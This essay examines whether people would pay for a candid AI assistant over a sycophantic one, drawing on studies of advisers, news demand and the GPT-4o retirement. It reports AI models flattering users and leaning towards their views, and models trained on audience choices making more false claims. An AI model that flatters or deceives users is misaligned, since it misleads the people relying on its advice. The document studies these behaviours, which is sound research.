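OpenAI has come closer than any experiment to charging real money for a warmer assistant. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers announced they had cancelled when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025. Platformer quotes an angry Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, or one for every 70,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time.

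OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but users on the free plan had to start paying to get it back. VentureBeat lists the plans that included it as Plus at $20 a month, Team at $30 and Pro at $200, along with the plans for large companies and education.

In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could keep using it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, the tailored assistants that users build within ChatGPT.

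The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it, because most ChatGPT users were on the free plan. If everyone who picked GPT-4o was a paying customer, its share among paying customers was 0.1% divided by the share of users who paid.

| Share of users who pay | GPT-4o's daily share among them |
|---|---|
| 32%, the share of American ChatGPT users on any paid plan in Zou's survey | 0.3% |
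| 8.5%, the worldwide share of weekly users in the third quarter of 2026 | 1.2% |
| 5%, in case fewer people paid in January 2026 | 2.0% |

The worldwide figure is the better guide, since OpenAI's 0.1% presumably covers users everywhere, while Zou surveyed only Americans on an online panel. If OpenAI divided by ChatGPT's daily users, the estimate would be lower than 1.2%, because subscribers probably use it more often and so make up a larger share of them. A reasonable guess is around 1% of paying customers.

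The number of GPT-4o users is just as uncertain. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it at about 100,000, or 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, who numbered as many as 910 million, the figure would be closer to 900,000. Both figures leave out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally. If a typical fan used it two days a week, the total would be 3.5 times the daily count.

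Even an exact count would not show what people would pay for warmth, because many other things affected whether they chose GPT-4o.

| What else affected the choice | Likely effect on GPT-4o's share |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 was the default, so people had to select GPT-4o | Lowered it |
| GPT-4o was older and did worse on many tasks | Lowered it |
| Later models were warmer and let users pick a friendly style | Lowered it |
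| Some people needed it for creative work or established routines | Raised it |
| A fault in the system that routed questions made GPT-5 seem worse at launch | Raised it at first |

The warmer later models are probably the most important of these. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. By January 2026, subscribers could get a friendlier tone without giving up the newer model's abilities. The 0.1% were therefore people who wanted GPT-4o in particular, and many of those who had left may have liked warmth just as much. They may also have cared more about quality, as participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seemed to.

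The price is also hard to interpret. A $20 subscription included newer models and higher usage limits as well as GPT-4o, and most subscribers who chose GPT-4o may have subscribed anyway. To estimate what GPT-4o was worth to them, we would need to know how many people subscribed when it came back and how many cancelled when OpenAI removed it. OpenAI has published neither number.

A small group cared a great deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to build their own versions, using the GPT-4o access OpenAI still sold to developers. People who go to that much trouble would probably pay well over $20 a month. But they seem to have missed GPT-4o's manner more than its agreement, so a candid assistant with the same manner might have kept some of them.

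### Paying to know, and paying not to

Economists and psychologists have more direct evidence on whether people will give up money to get or avoid unwelcome information, though none of it involves AI assistants.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied how people respond to feedback on their intelligence and looks. They gave participants objective information about how they compared with others, then measured what they would pay to learn more. People who received good news revised their beliefs roughly as the laws of probability require. Those who received bad news gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence and were averse to learning more. When the information wasn't about the participants, it made no difference whether it was good or bad.

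How much extra a person would pay for candour may therefore depend on what the assistant has just told them. The baker might bid $26 for the candid version after it approves the $45 price, but much less after it points out the $11 loss, even though the second conversation was more valuable. The worst time for a company to ask customers to renew would be just after the assistant has corrected them. For a fair estimate, researchers should take bids after both kinds of answer.

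Feelings are only part of why people want information. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) distinguish its use in making decisions from curiosity and from the wish to dwell on good news and ignore bad in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*. A beauty ranking is of little use in any decision, so participants in that experiment had little practical reason to hear bad news they wanted to avoid. The baker's delivery costs are also unpleasant to hear about, but knowing them can save a business.

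People already pay for news, which can agree or disagree with them. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) ran experiments with more than 7,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They told voters that an outlet was biased to the left, biased to the right or unbiased, and then measured demand for a newsletter based on its articles. Right-wing voters wanted the newsletter much less if the outlet was biased to the left, but not if it was biased to the right. Left-wing voters showed the reverse pattern.

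People who cared only about accuracy would have avoided both kinds of bias. People who cared only about hearing their own side would have preferred the friendly bias to no bias at all. The results suggest that readers care about both. Let *a* be what a reader loses from any bias, and *c* what the reader gains when the bias is friendly or loses when it is hostile. Compared with an unbiased outlet,

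value of a friendly bias = *c* − *a*

value of a hostile bias = −*c* − *a*

If a friendly bias barely changes demand, the comfort it adds (*c*) must roughly equal the accuracy it takes away (*a*). A hostile bias reduces both, so it lowers demand by about 2*a*. An outlet that removed a bias its readers liked would gain about as much from accuracy as it lost in comfort, so it could charge almost nothing extra for being fair.

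The same could be true of an assistant that stops leaning towards the user on political questions. But *a* should be much larger when an error costs the user money. A slanted article about tax policy rarely costs a reader anything, but a slanted answer about delivery costs could lose the baker $11 a month on every subscriber. The formula therefore suggests that users would pay more for candour on practical questions, even if they would not on political ones.

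*Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (2022), by the same three economists, tested demand among Democrats for a newsletter that promised fact-checking. When the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but hardly changed overall demand, because it attracted moderates and put off people with strong views. When the stories came from a source on the other side, fact-checking raised demand. People may therefore want checking more when they expect it to catch someone else's errors, which would be a problem for a company whose selling point is that it checks the customer.

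### The price of avoiding the other side

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, tested whether people would give up money to avoid opposing opinions. They asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal, and entered them in a draw for $10. To keep the prize at $10, participants had to read eight statements against their own position and answer a question about each. If they chose to read eight statements on their own side instead, the prize fell to $7.

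About 63% took the smaller prize, and supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage did so about equally often. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 245 people, 62% took the smaller prize. In later surveys, people said they expected that hearing the other side's views would frustrate and tire them and harm their relationship with the person expressing those views. Already knowing the other side's arguments did not explain why people avoided them.

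Most people in the experiment chose to avoid disagreement, but they gave up much less than $3 to do so. They lost the $3 only if they won the draw, and Frimer and colleagues did not tell them the odds. With one prize among 202 people, the average cost of choosing the friendly statements would be about 1.5 cents. A preference that most people will act on for 1.5 cents might disappear at $1. The researchers also acknowledge that, without a neutral reading option, they can't tell how many people were avoiding the other side and how many were seeking out their own.

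The statements were also closer to a challenging assistant than to a candid one, because they opposed the reader's view regardless of its merits. Nobody had asked for them or had a decision that depended on them. The baker, by contrast, has asked whether to go to the bank, and an objection could change the answer. However, the 37% who chose the opposing statements may have wanted only the larger prize, so they would not necessarily pay for disagreement.

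Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019) found that people overestimate how unpleasant hearing opposing views will be, so someone who has never used a candid assistant might bid too little for it. Suppose the baker bids $18 for the candid version before trying it and $24 after using it for a month, and would pay $20 for the ordinary version both times. The premium would rise from −$2 to +$4, and a company that relied on the first bid would wrongly conclude that it had to offer a discount.

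Even after using a candid assistant, people might not prefer it to a sycophantic one. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the challenging assistant still found it less helpful than others found the sycophantic one. People can overestimate how unpleasant disagreement will be and still find agreement more pleasant. A company could measure how much of customers' reluctance comes from this overestimate by giving them a free month of the candid version and taking real-money bids for both versions before and after. During that month, customers would need to make some decisions whose results they could see by the end, because otherwise they would learn how the corrections felt but not what the corrections had saved them.

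## How clients treat blunt human advisers

Until a company runs such a trial, the nearest evidence comes from research on how human advisers behave and how people react to them. Doctors, teachers and financial advisers often know things their clients would rather not hear.

### Disliking the messenger

People blame messengers for bad news, even though it is unreasonable to do so. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) showed this in 11 experiments. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat, and participants won an extra $2 or nothing depending on whether it was odd or even. A colleague then read the number out. Participants who lost rated this colleague as less likeable than winners did.

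*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of the other experiments. In one, participants imagined a hospital visit in which one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and another scheduled their next appointment. When the result was bad, they liked the first nurse less but not the second, so their disappointment did not spread to everyone present. In another, participants imagined an airline employee announcing a three-hour delay. They liked the employee even less if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot, which made the delay seem unfair.

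People also suspected the messenger's motives. Some participants bet 50 cents on whether the main headline in the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who lost thought the researcher who told them had hoped they would lose. In the last two experiments, John and colleagues varied the messenger's motives separately from the news, and people disliked the messenger less when they learned that the messenger meant well.

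John and colleagues found that people dislike the person who delivers bad news more when the news is unexpected, as the $11 loss probably will be to the baker who expects 2,000 subscribers. They also found that this dislike is distinct from the reaction to information that people merely disagree with. A candid adviser both brings bad news and disagrees with the client, and so may provoke both reactions.

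However, nobody can act on news of a lost bet, whereas the baker can still raise the price. People can also dislike an adviser and keep going back, as many patients do. Warren mentions that participants in one study also judged bearers of bad news as less competent, which should worry a seller of advice more than dislike does.

### Honesty goes better than people expect

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, randomly assigned people to be honest, kind or attentive to how they communicated in every conversation for three days. Others only imagined doing so. Being honest was more enjoyable, brought people closer to others and did less harm to their relationships than people expected. They made no such error about being kind or attentive. In two laboratory experiments, participants disclosed personal information or gave negative feedback to someone they had a relationship with,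 and they overestimated how badly the other person would react.

Dorison, Minson and Rogers found a similar error among listeners, who overestimate how unpleasant it will be to hear opposing views. A developer that relies on intuition might therefore make its assistant more agreeable than users need. A/B tests that included a candid version could correct this mistake.

Levine and Cohen compared how honesty went with how people predicted it would go, so their results don't show that listeners like criticism as much as praise. A company that expects to lose 10% of its subscribers through candour, and loses only 4%, was too pessimistic but still has fewer subscribers. Participants could also draw on existing relationships, whereas a new subscriber doesn't have a friend's years of kinder remarks to weigh against a harsh one.

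More recent research suggests that appearing honest may matter as much as being honest. In *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, Le (2025) studied couples' honesty about a change one partner had requested. Relationships benefited from the honesty that partners expressed and perceived, even when they misjudged each other's honesty. In their review of the field, *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, Le and Chopik (2025) add that friends agree very little about which of them are honest. If friends find this hard to judge, software buyers will too, and a company might do well with an assistant that only sounds candid.

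Le and Chopik also argue that honesty doesn't always help. Honest feedback at work improves relationships and helps people grow, especially when the speaker makes it easy to accept. But telling people their cooking is bad can hurt them needlessly and damage the relationship.

### Financial advisers who agree when it pays

Many advisers may never find out how clients would take a correction, because they don't offer one. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained auditors visited financial advisers and presented different investment portfolios. Some auditors were chasing returns, which means buying whatever has recently risen. This is usually a mistake, but it generates business for advisers. Others held low-fee index funds, which spread money across a whole market and earn advisers little.

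The advisers tended to approve of the first strategy and question the second, the opposite of what a candid adviser would have done. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. They generally failed to correct clients' biases and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers.

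Fear of upsetting clients cannot fully explain this, since the advisers were willing to contradict people who held index funds. The advisers' own income explains it better. The study, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, recorded what advisers recommended, but not whether real clients would have left a more candid adviser. It therefore provides evidence about how candid advisers are, but little about whether clients want candour.

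An assistant could develop both faults if its maker trained it to increase revenue. It might encourage the baker's plan because a new business would bring months of questions. Under metered pricing, it might also object to a good plan because another round of revisions is billable. A buyer who sees only that an assistant disagrees a lot can't tell whether it is being candid or creating more work to bill for.

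### Students who rate a course before they need it

Clients usually rate an adviser before they know how the advice turned out. The United States Air Force Academy is an unusually good place to test how much this matters, because it randomly assigns students to professors in required introductory courses and then requires them to take more advanced courses that build on the first. At an ordinary university, students could distort the comparison by picking an easy professor or avoiding the subject afterwards.

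In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records on 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007 to estimate how much each professor raised students' results in an introductory course and in later ones. They then compared both estimates with the students' evaluations of the professors. Professors who raised results more in the introductory course got better evaluations, but on average their students did worse in the later courses.

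The evaluations predicted how well students did in the course they had just taken, so students noticed something real. But the evaluations were poor predictors of how students did later, which students could not yet see. Similarly, a thumbs-up for an AI assistant could be a good sign that the answer solved the immediate problem but a poor sign of how the user's plan will turn out.

Orzel, a blogger who discussed the paper, describes the negative correlation between professors' effects on the two sets of results as small. Some popular professors may have prepared students narrowly for the exam, while less popular ones taught the subject in more depth. Carrell and West studied teaching in general and did not measure how bluntly anyone criticised students' work. Their study therefore shows that ratings can miss later benefits, but not that blunt teachers provide them.

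### Satisfied patients

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) looked for a similar gap in medicine. They used national survey data on 51,946 American adults, which measured satisfaction in one year and the use and cost of care in the next. They also tracked deaths among 36,428 of these adults over an average of 3.9 years.

| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter of patients, compared with the least satisfied |
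|---|---|
| **Odds of a hospital admission** | 12% higher |
| **Total spending on care** | 9% higher |
| **Spending on prescription drugs** | 9% higher |
| **Risk of death** | 26% higher |

*Results from Fenton and colleagues, adjusted for differences in health, insurance and background.*

According to The Hospitalist, 3.8% of those followed died. At that rate, a 26% increase is about one extra death per 100 patients over nearly four years. Fenton told Medical Economics that satisfied patients may receive more unnecessary care, which pleases them but exposes them to risks without benefit. If so, doctors who refuse to order unnecessary scans would get lower scores even though their patients would be healthier.

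But the study is observational, and people who were becoming seriously ill may have seen their doctors more often and appreciated them more. The study adjusted for chronic disease and self-reported health, and leaving out the sickest patients hardly changed the results on use and cost. Neither step can remove differences in health that the survey did not measure.

The size of the effect on deaths is also suspicious. MetaFilter's *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes a response by the physician Brenda Sirovich, who was concerned that the 26% excess in deaths was far larger than the 12% excess in hospital admissions. If unnecessary care were killing people, one would expect the most satisfied patients to receive much more care than the others, but they received only a little more. The safer conclusion is that high satisfaction does not guarantee good care. The study is weak evidence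 that pleasing patients harms them, and it did not measure how often doctors told patients something unwelcome.

### Rude staff in luxury shops

When people are shopping, bad treatment seems to raise the price they will pay. Ward and Dahl (2014), in *Should the Devil Sell Prada?*, report four studies in which shoppers who felt rejected by a brand liked it more and would pay more. According to SMU's *Eyeing that pricey handbag?*, they would pay 10% more in one experiment. Ward got the idea when a condescending salesman made her want an expensive bag even more.

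Published descriptions of the method conflict. SMU, Ward's university, describes actors in a simulated shop, whereas Pacific Standard's *Rude Salespeople Make You Buy Fancy Things* describes four online surveys in which people imagined dealing with sales staff. Neither describes customers paying in a real shop. The result also depended on the brand, because condescension had little effect on people's desire to buy from affordable chains such as Gap.

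This rudeness works as a signal of status. It suggests that the brand is not for everyone, and buying the bag lets the shopper prove that they belong. It tells the shopper nothing about whether the bag is well made or whether they can afford it. Suppose that 30% of purchases are mistakes and that the salesman snubs the same share of shoppers, *s*, whether or not they are about to make one. The chance that a snubbed shopper is making a mistake is

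*P*(mistake, given a snub) = 0.3 · *s* / (0.3 · *s* + 0.7 · *s*) = 0.3

which is exactly what it was before. The candid assistant in the earlier example objects to 80% of wrong plans and 10% of good ones. An objection from it raises the chance that the plan is wrong from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. The baker would be paying for that increase, and insults cannot provide it.

Status is also hard to sell when hundreds of millions of people use the same product and most of them pay nothing. An expensive assistant that accepted few customers might sell status, but those customers would be paying extra for exclusivity. A company that made its assistant harsher because of Ward and Dahl's findings would probably get only the dislike that John and colleagues found.

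### Expertise

Blunt advisers probably do better when clients think they are competent and well-meaning, have asked for an honest opinion, and can check it. Some reactions to advice seem to carry over to AI, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the affirming reply whether they thought a person or a program had written it. Each of these conditions may still work differently when the adviser is a program.

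The evidence on expertise is indirect. Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how to lie*, an article on research into honesty, reports that most people want a doctor to give a cancer diagnosis gently but frankly. Patients accept frankness partly because they already regard the doctor as an expert. But real expertise does not always make an adviser popular. Carrell and West found that students of higher-ranked, more experienced mathematics and science professors did worse in the current course but better in later ones. Since student evaluations followed results in the current course, these professors may have got little credit for their expertise.

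A human expert can point to a licence or 20 years of practice before giving unwelcome advice. An AI assistant answers questions about baking, tax and personal disputes with the same fluency, so users have less evidence of its expertise and may judge it by the answer itself. This puts the assistant at a disadvantage when it disagrees with them, because people trusted the less agreeable assistant less in experiments by Naveed and Fain and by Cheng and colleagues.

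A company could try to establish its assistant's competence first. Before commenting on the baker's plan, for example, the assistant could show how often it has found real errors in other small businesses' accounts. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants that record and then giving everyone the same objection. If the record helped, trust would fall less among those who saw it.

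### Good intent

This condition has the best experimental support, because John and colleagues varied the messenger's motives directly. According to Chicago Booth, people care more about others' good intentions than about their honesty. Levine (2020) argues that people tend to equate the two, although honesty can serve the speaker. For example, a worker may truthfully criticise a rival's presentation skills in order to get ahead.

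So people may admire honesty in general and still distrust someone who has just disappointed them. This is a problem for a company selling candour, because the word "honest" would help in an advertisement, before customers have heard anything unwelcome, but might do little when they are corrected.

An AI assistant has no career to advance, but its maker has commercial interests, so users who suspect human messengers without cause could also suspect the company. They may be most suspicious on subjects where they already expect others to take sides. That would explain why participants in earlier experiments considered a disagreeing chatbot biased when it discussed politics, but as objective as a sycophantic one when it discussed personal conflicts.

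A good way for advisers to show their intent is to give advice that visibly costs them money. A financial adviser who recommends an index fund gives up fees, and the client can see that. Similarly, an assistant could tell a subscriber that a cheaper plan would be enough. Correcting the baker's arithmetic doesn't visibly give up any income, so it is weaker evidence of whose side the assistant is on.

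Wording may help too. Chicago Booth describes five experiments by Hamilton, Vohs and McGill on online reviews that introduced criticism with phrases such as "I'll be honest" or "don't get me wrong". Readers found these reviews more believable and their writers more likeable, and were also more likely to pay more for the product. An assistant could easily add such phrases, but a sycophantic one could also use them to introduce praise. Users who saw the same phrase in every reply would presumably learn to ignore it.

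### Having asked, in time to act

People usually ask an assistant something before it responds, but that doesn't guarantee it meets this condition, because a question can be a request for reassurance. The baker who asks whether the plan is ready for the bank may want an assessment, or may have an appointment in an hour and want encouragement.

Whether people think an adviser should tell the truth depends partly on timing. In an example from Chicago Booth, a colleague asks what you think of the ugly suit they plan to wear for a presentation. Many people think it acceptable to say the suit looks fine if the presentation is about to start and there is nothing else to wear, but most want the truth told if the presentation is tomorrow, because the colleague can still change. Levine attributes this difference to people weighing the immediate hurt against whether the truth has any practical use.

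This carries over well to an AI assistant, except that a colleague can see you are already wearing the suit, while an assistant often doesn't know whether the baker has signed the loan and could ask. If the baker has signed, the loss still matters, but the useful reply is about raising the price or cutting delivery costs, and judging the decision to borrow can wait.

Selecting ChatGPT's "candid" personality is a weaker request for frankness than asking for it in the moment, because the user is asking for frankness in general, perhaps months before the conversation in which it hurts. What people say they want in advance is also a poor guide to what they will choose. A reader of Ibrahim and colleagues' survey would not have expected most people to choose the sycophantic assistant.

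Staying silent has risks too. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, Levine and colleagues studied situations where the truth would hurt and a lie would comfort. Speakers often thought it best to say nothing, but their listeners preferred the lie. Some patients would rather have false hope than no prognosis. An assistant that withholds its verdict could therefore leave an anxious user more worried, while other users may take the lack of criticism as approval.

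### A result the client can check

Advisers can get away with bad advice when clients can't check it. On a $100,000 portfolio, an extra percentage point in annual fees costs about $1,000 a year, and the client may not notice the loss when the market moves the total by several times as much. Similarly, a patient who feels well after an unnecessary scan can't tell that it was unnecessary. The Air Force students got a check on their professors only after they had filled in the evaluations.

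An AI assistant may have an advantage here, because it can easily show its working. The baker doesn't need to trust it about the $11 loss, since anyone can redo the sum. An objection to a piece of code is just as easy to check, by running the code. Forecasts of subscriber numbers and advice about quarrels are much harder to verify.

Where users do see the results, a few objections can help them tell a candid assistant from one that objects to equally many plans but picks them at random. The candid assistant's objections are right about 77% of the time, compared with 30% for the random one. Each objection that proves right multiplies the odds that the baker has the candid assistant by 77/30, or about 2.6, and each one that proves wrong cuts the odds to about a third of what they were. If the baker starts with even odds, three correct objections in a row raise them to about 17 to 1.

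Both assistants object to 31% of plans, so a baker with one risky plan a month would wait about ten months for three objections. Subscribers can cancel long before that. A company could shorten the wait by inviting new customers to submit old plans without revealing how they turned out. The baker could enter last year's idea for a market stall and see whether the assistant finds the problem that made it fail. People who follow a warning never see the loss it prevented, but the baker would already know how the stall turned out. Criticism of a plan the baker has already given up should also hurt less.

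## The argument that competition rewards flattery

A company that could prove its assistant's candour in this way might still decide not to sell it, because its rivals could earn more by flattering. One argument holds that competition makes this almost inevitable:

1. Users prefer an assistant that agrees with them.
2. They do not discount its agreement, so flattery persuades them as well as pleasing them.
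3. Their preference affects how much companies earn.
4. Companies design and train their assistants to earn as much as possible.
5. Nothing else restrains them.
6. Candid assistants therefore lose customers to flattering ones.

If any of the first five statements is false, the argument fails, although candid assistants could still lose for some other reason.

### Every model leans towards the user

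The best evidence that users prefer agreement is that most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the sycophantic assistant. The best objection is that extra sycophancy did not make people more eager to reuse the chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Together, the two results suggest that users have a preferred level of agreement. If so, companies would settle near that level instead of adding more flattery and making assistants worse every year, as they would if users always wanted more agreement.

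To see which is happening, Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. They sent each model the same 60 opening messages, two for each of their 30 decision tasks. The user leaned a different way in each of the two messages. Another AI model then counted the arguments in the replies that supported or opposed the user's leaning.

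All 102 models gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The share of supporting arguments fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, and the p-value of 0.766 implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. Sycophancy could therefore be rising by 1.3 points a year. Even at that rate, it would take more than ten years to rise by the 15 points that separated the ordinary chatbot in the experiment from the more sycophantic one.

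This is good evidence against a race towards ever more flattery. It is consistent with a market that has settled at a level of flattery users like. It is still bad news for anyone hoping to buy a candid assistant, since none of the 17 companies had a model that gave both sides equal support. But competition is not the only possible reason they share this fault. Companies train their models in similar ways, so they could all have ended up with it without gaining any customers from it.

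The comparison also covers only first replies to standard economic problems, so it leaves out what happens when a user argues back. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) partly fills this gap. From a sample of 1 million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality.

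Users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Anthropic thinks that pushback, together with hearing only one side of the story, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. If so, Claude flatters people more about relationships because they push back more often, rather than because Anthropic found that flattery sells best there.

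The 9% rate is compatible with the finding that every model is sycophantic, because the two studies use different standards. Conlon and Schwardmann counted any average lean towards the user. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly. A reply with three arguments for the baker's plan and two against could easily pass Anthropic's test.

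### Users who correct for the slant

People who know that an adviser flatters them can allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann describe this with a simple model in which the assistant takes its own estimate and shifts it towards the user's leaning. A user who has learned the usual size of the shift subtracts it, then averages the result with their own view:

final estimate = *w* · own view + (1 − *w*) · (answer − expected slant)

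Here *w* is the weight the user gives to their own view. Suppose the assistant estimates 300 subscribers but usually adds 900 for a hopeful user, so it tells the baker 1,200. The baker expected 2,000 and gives both views equal weight.

| | Slant the baker subtracts | Advice after the correction | Baker's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baker knows the usual slant** | 900 | 300 | 1,150 |
| **Baker is unaware of any slant** | 0 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
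| **Baker knows the usual slant, but the assistant now adds 1,200** | 900 | 600 | 1,300 |

*Invented figures.*

The baker who knows the slant expects 1,150 subscribers, the same number as with a candid assistant. The unaware baker expects 450 more. The last row shows that even an experienced user can be misled when an assistant becomes more sycophantic than usual, as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

The experiment gives this account some support. The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push them apart. The more sycophantic version, which had a larger slant than people were used to, had no significant effect either way. But more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments opposed the user's leaning, so people may simply have found some of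 them convincing, without correcting for its slant.

There are also good reasons to doubt that most users make the right correction. Participants in earlier experiments described sycophantic chatbots as objective or unbiased, and people can't correct for a slant they don't notice. The slant also varies by topic, so a user who learned how much to discount Claude's advice on careers would probably discount too little on relationships, where Anthropic found sycophancy more often.

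If users discount their assistant's flattery, the case for flattery is weaker, but this doesn't create much demand for candour. Users who correct for the flattery perfectly would gain no accuracy by switching to a candid assistant, and users who are unaware of it see no reason to switch. The users most willing to pay for candour should be those who know that their assistant flatters them but can't tell by how much.

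In the same model, such people lose some of the benefit of advice. Suppose the baker's guess and the assistant's estimate are equally uncertain. Advice from a candid assistant, or from one whose slant the baker knows, halves the variance of the baker's error. If the size of the slant is as uncertain as the estimate, the advice removes only a third of the variance.

### When a preference becomes revenue

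The most direct evidence that flattery is profitable is a report by OpenAI employees that people returned more often to the update the company later withdrew. But more visits do not always mean more revenue. Free users bring in more advertising revenue when they visit more, while a subscriber who returns for more praise pays nothing extra and adds to the company's computing costs. A business that pays by usage may notice that longer conversations raise its bill and question whether they are worth the cost.

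In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) quote a 1938 account of newspaper editors in the American South. The editors personally opposed lynching, but their papers reflected the views of readers, whose goodwill the papers depended on for revenue.

Those readers did not suffer for what the editorials got wrong, whereas the baker would lose money from an error about delivery costs. Flattery should therefore be most profitable when the mistake harms someone other than the user. If an assistant wrongly tells the baker that a quarrel was entirely the sister's fault, much of the harm falls on the sister, who doesn't decide whether to renew the subscription.

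### Training models to win an audience

A company that trains a model on whatever wins customers can end up with a dishonest model without meaning to. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

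The trained models competed head-to-head against the originals, so a 50% win rate would mean the two were evenly matched. A separate AI model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

| Task and model | Wins above 50% after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Sales, Qwen** | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
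| **Elections, Llama** | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| **Social media, Llama** | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |

*Results from El and Zou for models trained on audience comments as well as choices.*

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model described a soft silicone material that was not in the product description. Human judges, like the simulated people, preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

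Two rows of the table fit the argument badly. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate. Training on an audience's choices can therefore make a model less honest even when dishonesty wins very little, and a model can also win without being dishonest. Unlike subscribers, the audience could not return a disappointing purchase or remember who had misled it. El and Zou measured deception, not agreement with the audience, so their results are only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

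Companies also train their models to be less sycophantic. After finding a lot of sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic wrote artificial training scenarios based on the ways users push back. Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's published principles for how Claude should behave. Anthropic then tested its new models on the opening parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In those about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

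The two models also differed in many other ways, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Still, a company that cared only about this year's revenue would have had little reason to start with relationship advice, where users push back most. But Anthropic earns most of its income from metered usage, so annoying some of these users may cost it less than it would a company that depends on consumers.

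### Flattery without a taste for it

Companies may have a reason to flatter even users who care only about accuracy. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi show how this can happen. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is on the subjects it handles best. A user asks about another subject and doesn't know whether the assistant is equally reliable there. The company wants the assistant to look as reliable as advertised, because users who conclude that it isn't will leave. The company decides in advance how the assistant will turn its estimates into answers, and the user knows this policy.

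Suppose the baker asks what share of subscribers will cancel in the first year, and expects 20%. The baker's guess is typically off by 10 percentage points. The assistant's evidence on this subject is also typically off by 10 points, but the company advertises an assistant whose evidence is off by only 5. Precision is one divided by the square of the typical error. Taking the precision of the baker's guess as 1, the assistant's actual precision is 1 and its advertised precision is 4. An honest assistant gives its evidence a weight of

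weight = precision of the evidence / (precision of the guess + precision of the evidence)

This is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the actual assistant and 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8 for one as good as advertised. If the baker's guess is 20% and the evidence points to 30%, the actual assistant's honest answer is 25%, 5 points above the guess. An assistant as good as advertised would answer 28%, 8 points above the guess.

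An assistant with better evidence can justify answers that are farther from what the user already believes. A company that wants its assistant to look more reliable therefore has a reason to push answers away from the user's belief, which is the opposite of flattery. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer *exaggerated* if it is farther from the user's belief than the assistant's honest estimate, and *sycophantic* if it is closer.

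| Answer | Type | When the company would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| **23%** | Sycophantic | Possible if the baker checks surprising answers more often |
| **25%** | Honest | Honesty on every question is never the best policy |
| **25.5%** | Exaggerated | The baker checks every answer |
| **25.7%** | Exaggerated | The baker checks half of all answers, chosen at random |
| **26.3%** | Exaggerated | The baker never checks |
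| **28%** | Exaggerated, but honest for an assistant as good as advertised | Too bold at any constant rate of checking |

*Calculated from Cheng and Reshidi's formulas.*

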